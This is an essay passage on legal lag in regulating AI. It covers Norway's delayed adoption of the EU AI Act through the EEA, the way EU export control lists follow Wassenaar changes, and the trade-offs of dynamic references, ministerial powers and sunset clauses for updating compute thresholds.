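The Commission did not mark its 2021 proposal for the AI Act as relevant to the EEA. The Council did so in its December 2022 version, and a Norwegian working group reached the same view in autumn 2023, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*. The main legal difficulty, according to the same page, is that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. Norway can't simply hand a foreign body that power over Norwegian companies, so the EEA Joint Committee has to agree an adaptation. Apart from such adaptations, Norway must adopt the regulation word for word.

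On 30 June 2025, Norway's government published a draft law that would make the EU's AI Act itself apply as Norwegian law, as TEK Norge's *Høringssvar* notes. The government planned to bring the law into force in late summer 2026. By August 2026, it still had not presented a bill and hoped to do so in spring 2027, depending on negotiations with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). The AI Act was not binding in Liechtenstein either, according to Lex Mundi's *AI Legislative Guide*.

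Meanwhile the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), this time including the label "Text with EEA relevance" in the title from the start. The amendments took effect in the EU on 27 July 2026, and Norway opened a consultation on them on 30 October (Teige, 2026, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*). That gap of about three months is short, but a consultation does not itself change any rules.

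If the bill arrives on time, Norway's parliament will receive it almost three years after the EU adopted the Act. The effect of this delay depends on the rule. Norway can adopt the Act and its amendments together, so Norwegian employers will not face the abandoned August 2026 deadline for hiring software and could still start complying at the same time as employers in the EU. But since 2 August 2026, companies in the EU have had to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, duties that do not apply in Norway. Norwegian companies must still follow these rules if people use their systems in the EU. Karianne Tung, then Norway's digitalisation minister, pointed out that data protection, criminal and copyright law still cover AI.

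Even a treaty designed to keep laws identical, with a permanent committee and a secretariat, leaves a lag of a year or more. A country outside the treaty that copies the AI Act has no such institutions but, unlike Norway, can choose which parts to copy.

### From Wassenaar to the EU's export list

Export controls are updated faster. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which raised its shared computer threshold in 2002, cannot make law. Its members agree on changes to a list, usually each December, and each government then has to write them into its own rules. The EU does this by amending the annex of its regulation on dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses.

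Until 2014, the European Parliament and the Council had to approve each update of the EU list in the annex through the full legislative procedure. Changes that export control groups had agreed from 2011 onwards reached the list only on 31 December 2014, after lawmakers had let the Commission update it by delegated act.

Later updates were quicker. Wassenaar members agreed a set of changes in December 2023. The Commission adopted them, along with changes from other export control groups, in Delegated Regulation 2024/2547 on 5 September 2024. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and the new list took effect on 8 November 2024. The process took about eleven months, most of it before the Commission's decision. That is close to the average wait in the EEA queue, but the eleven months cover every step from agreement to binding law.

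A jurisdiction that copies its rules from an outside source needs some way to update them when the source is blocked from changing. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member, so one hostile government can block any change. Several members had already introduced national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment without waiting for the group. In its next update, which took effect on 15 November 2025, the Commission added such items to the EU list although Wassenaar had never formally agreed on them. If the EU's law had referred to the Wassenaar list "as amended from time to time", it would not have covered these items.

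### Objections to automatic updates

The usual complaint about dynamic references is that they bind people to rules their representatives never voted on. Norwegians have argued about this for decades. The Norwegian government accepts in its *Arbeidsprogrammet for EU- og EØS-saker 2026* that new packages of EU law often raise questions of principle about self-government. According to Stortinget's *Dokument 19*, a working group of Norway's parliament wants the government to consult it while Norway can still influence the EU's drafts. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein can comment on EU proposals but have no vote.

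Norway and the other EEA states outside the EU can refuse to take over an EU act. Under the EEA agreement, if the two sides can't agree on an act, the part of the agreement it affects is normally suspended after six months. Norway came closest to this in 2011, when its government said it would not accept an EU directive opening postal services to competition. A new government dropped the objection two years later. No state has fully used the right to refuse. It may still give Norway some leverage in negotiations, but suspension is a large enough penalty that a refusal over a compute threshold would be surprising.

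A country that copies EU law without a treaty can make later changes easier to reject. Its law could adopt each EU change 90 days after it applies in Europe unless the minister declines it by regulation. The legislature would then have time to object, and the copy would stay current if no one acted.

Constitutions can also prevent automatic updates. Courts in several US states have held that a legislature may adopt the existing version of a federal rule but not future versions, because adopting those would give lawmaking power to another body. In those states, drafters would have to rely on a state official to confirm each change. This is slower than an automatic update, but an official can confirm a new number in an afternoon.

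A dynamic reference also imports changes that the source made for its own reasons. If the EU raised its threshold to help French and German companies, for example, a country with no such companies would lose oversight of the same models and gain nothing. If the source makes a mistake, the follower's companies are bound by it until the source corrects it. A fixed copy includes only the mistakes that existed on the day of copying, but it misses the later corrections.

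A law that refers to its source also risks the source being repealed. If South Korea's decree had referred to the threshold in the US order instead of stating 10^26, it would have pointed to a rule that was revoked before the decree was drafted. The EEA has a milder case. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on sharing data. The proposal is listed by Dokumendiregistrid, a copy of an Estonian government register. Within about six weeks, the EEA committee decided to incorporate the act into EEA law. The Commission wanted to move much of the act's content into another law, so a reference to the old article numbers could fail even where the rule survived.

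Drafters can add a sentence to cover repeal of the source law, for example by keeping the last valid number in force for two years while the legislature decides what to do.

### Whether anyone uses the power to update

A ministerial power avoids most of these objections, since a domestic official makes each change and answers for it. Norway's draft AI law contains open powers to make regulations. Nav, the country's welfare agency, supported them in its *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025) because officials could fill in the details as they gained experience. But a minister can leave such a power unused, as the Commission has done with its power over its own threshold.

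A duty to review helps for a while. After a 1999 order to review American computer export limits every six months, presidents announced four new limits by January 2002, but the next change didn't come until 2006. A review can reasonably end without a change, but computers change a lot in four years.

Expiry clauses are meant to force a decision, but a government can get around them, as happened with the same export controls. The statute behind the controls, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired in August 1994, and President Clinton kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency. Congress revived the act in 2000, but it lapsed again in August 2001, and presidents renewed the emergency every year until Congress passed a replacement in August 2018. Most revisions to the computer thresholds therefore rested on emergency powers, and the expiry date neither ended the rules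 nor made Congress rethink them.

American states tried expiry dates on a larger scale. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 of them passed "sunset" laws, which close a state agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results in 1990 and found that about a dozen states had repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took so much time and money. The comparison is loose, because closing an agency is a much bigger step than changing a threshold. Still, a legislature that struggles to review its agencies on schedule may also struggle to review thresholds set in floating-point operations.

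What happens by default when a provision expires probably matters more than the expiry date. The Commission's power to amend the AI Act's threshold lasts five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A jurisdiction that copies the Act could put an expiry date on the threshold's value alone. For example, if nobody had renewed the 10^25 threshold by 2030, it would rise to 10^26, and the duty to register would continue.
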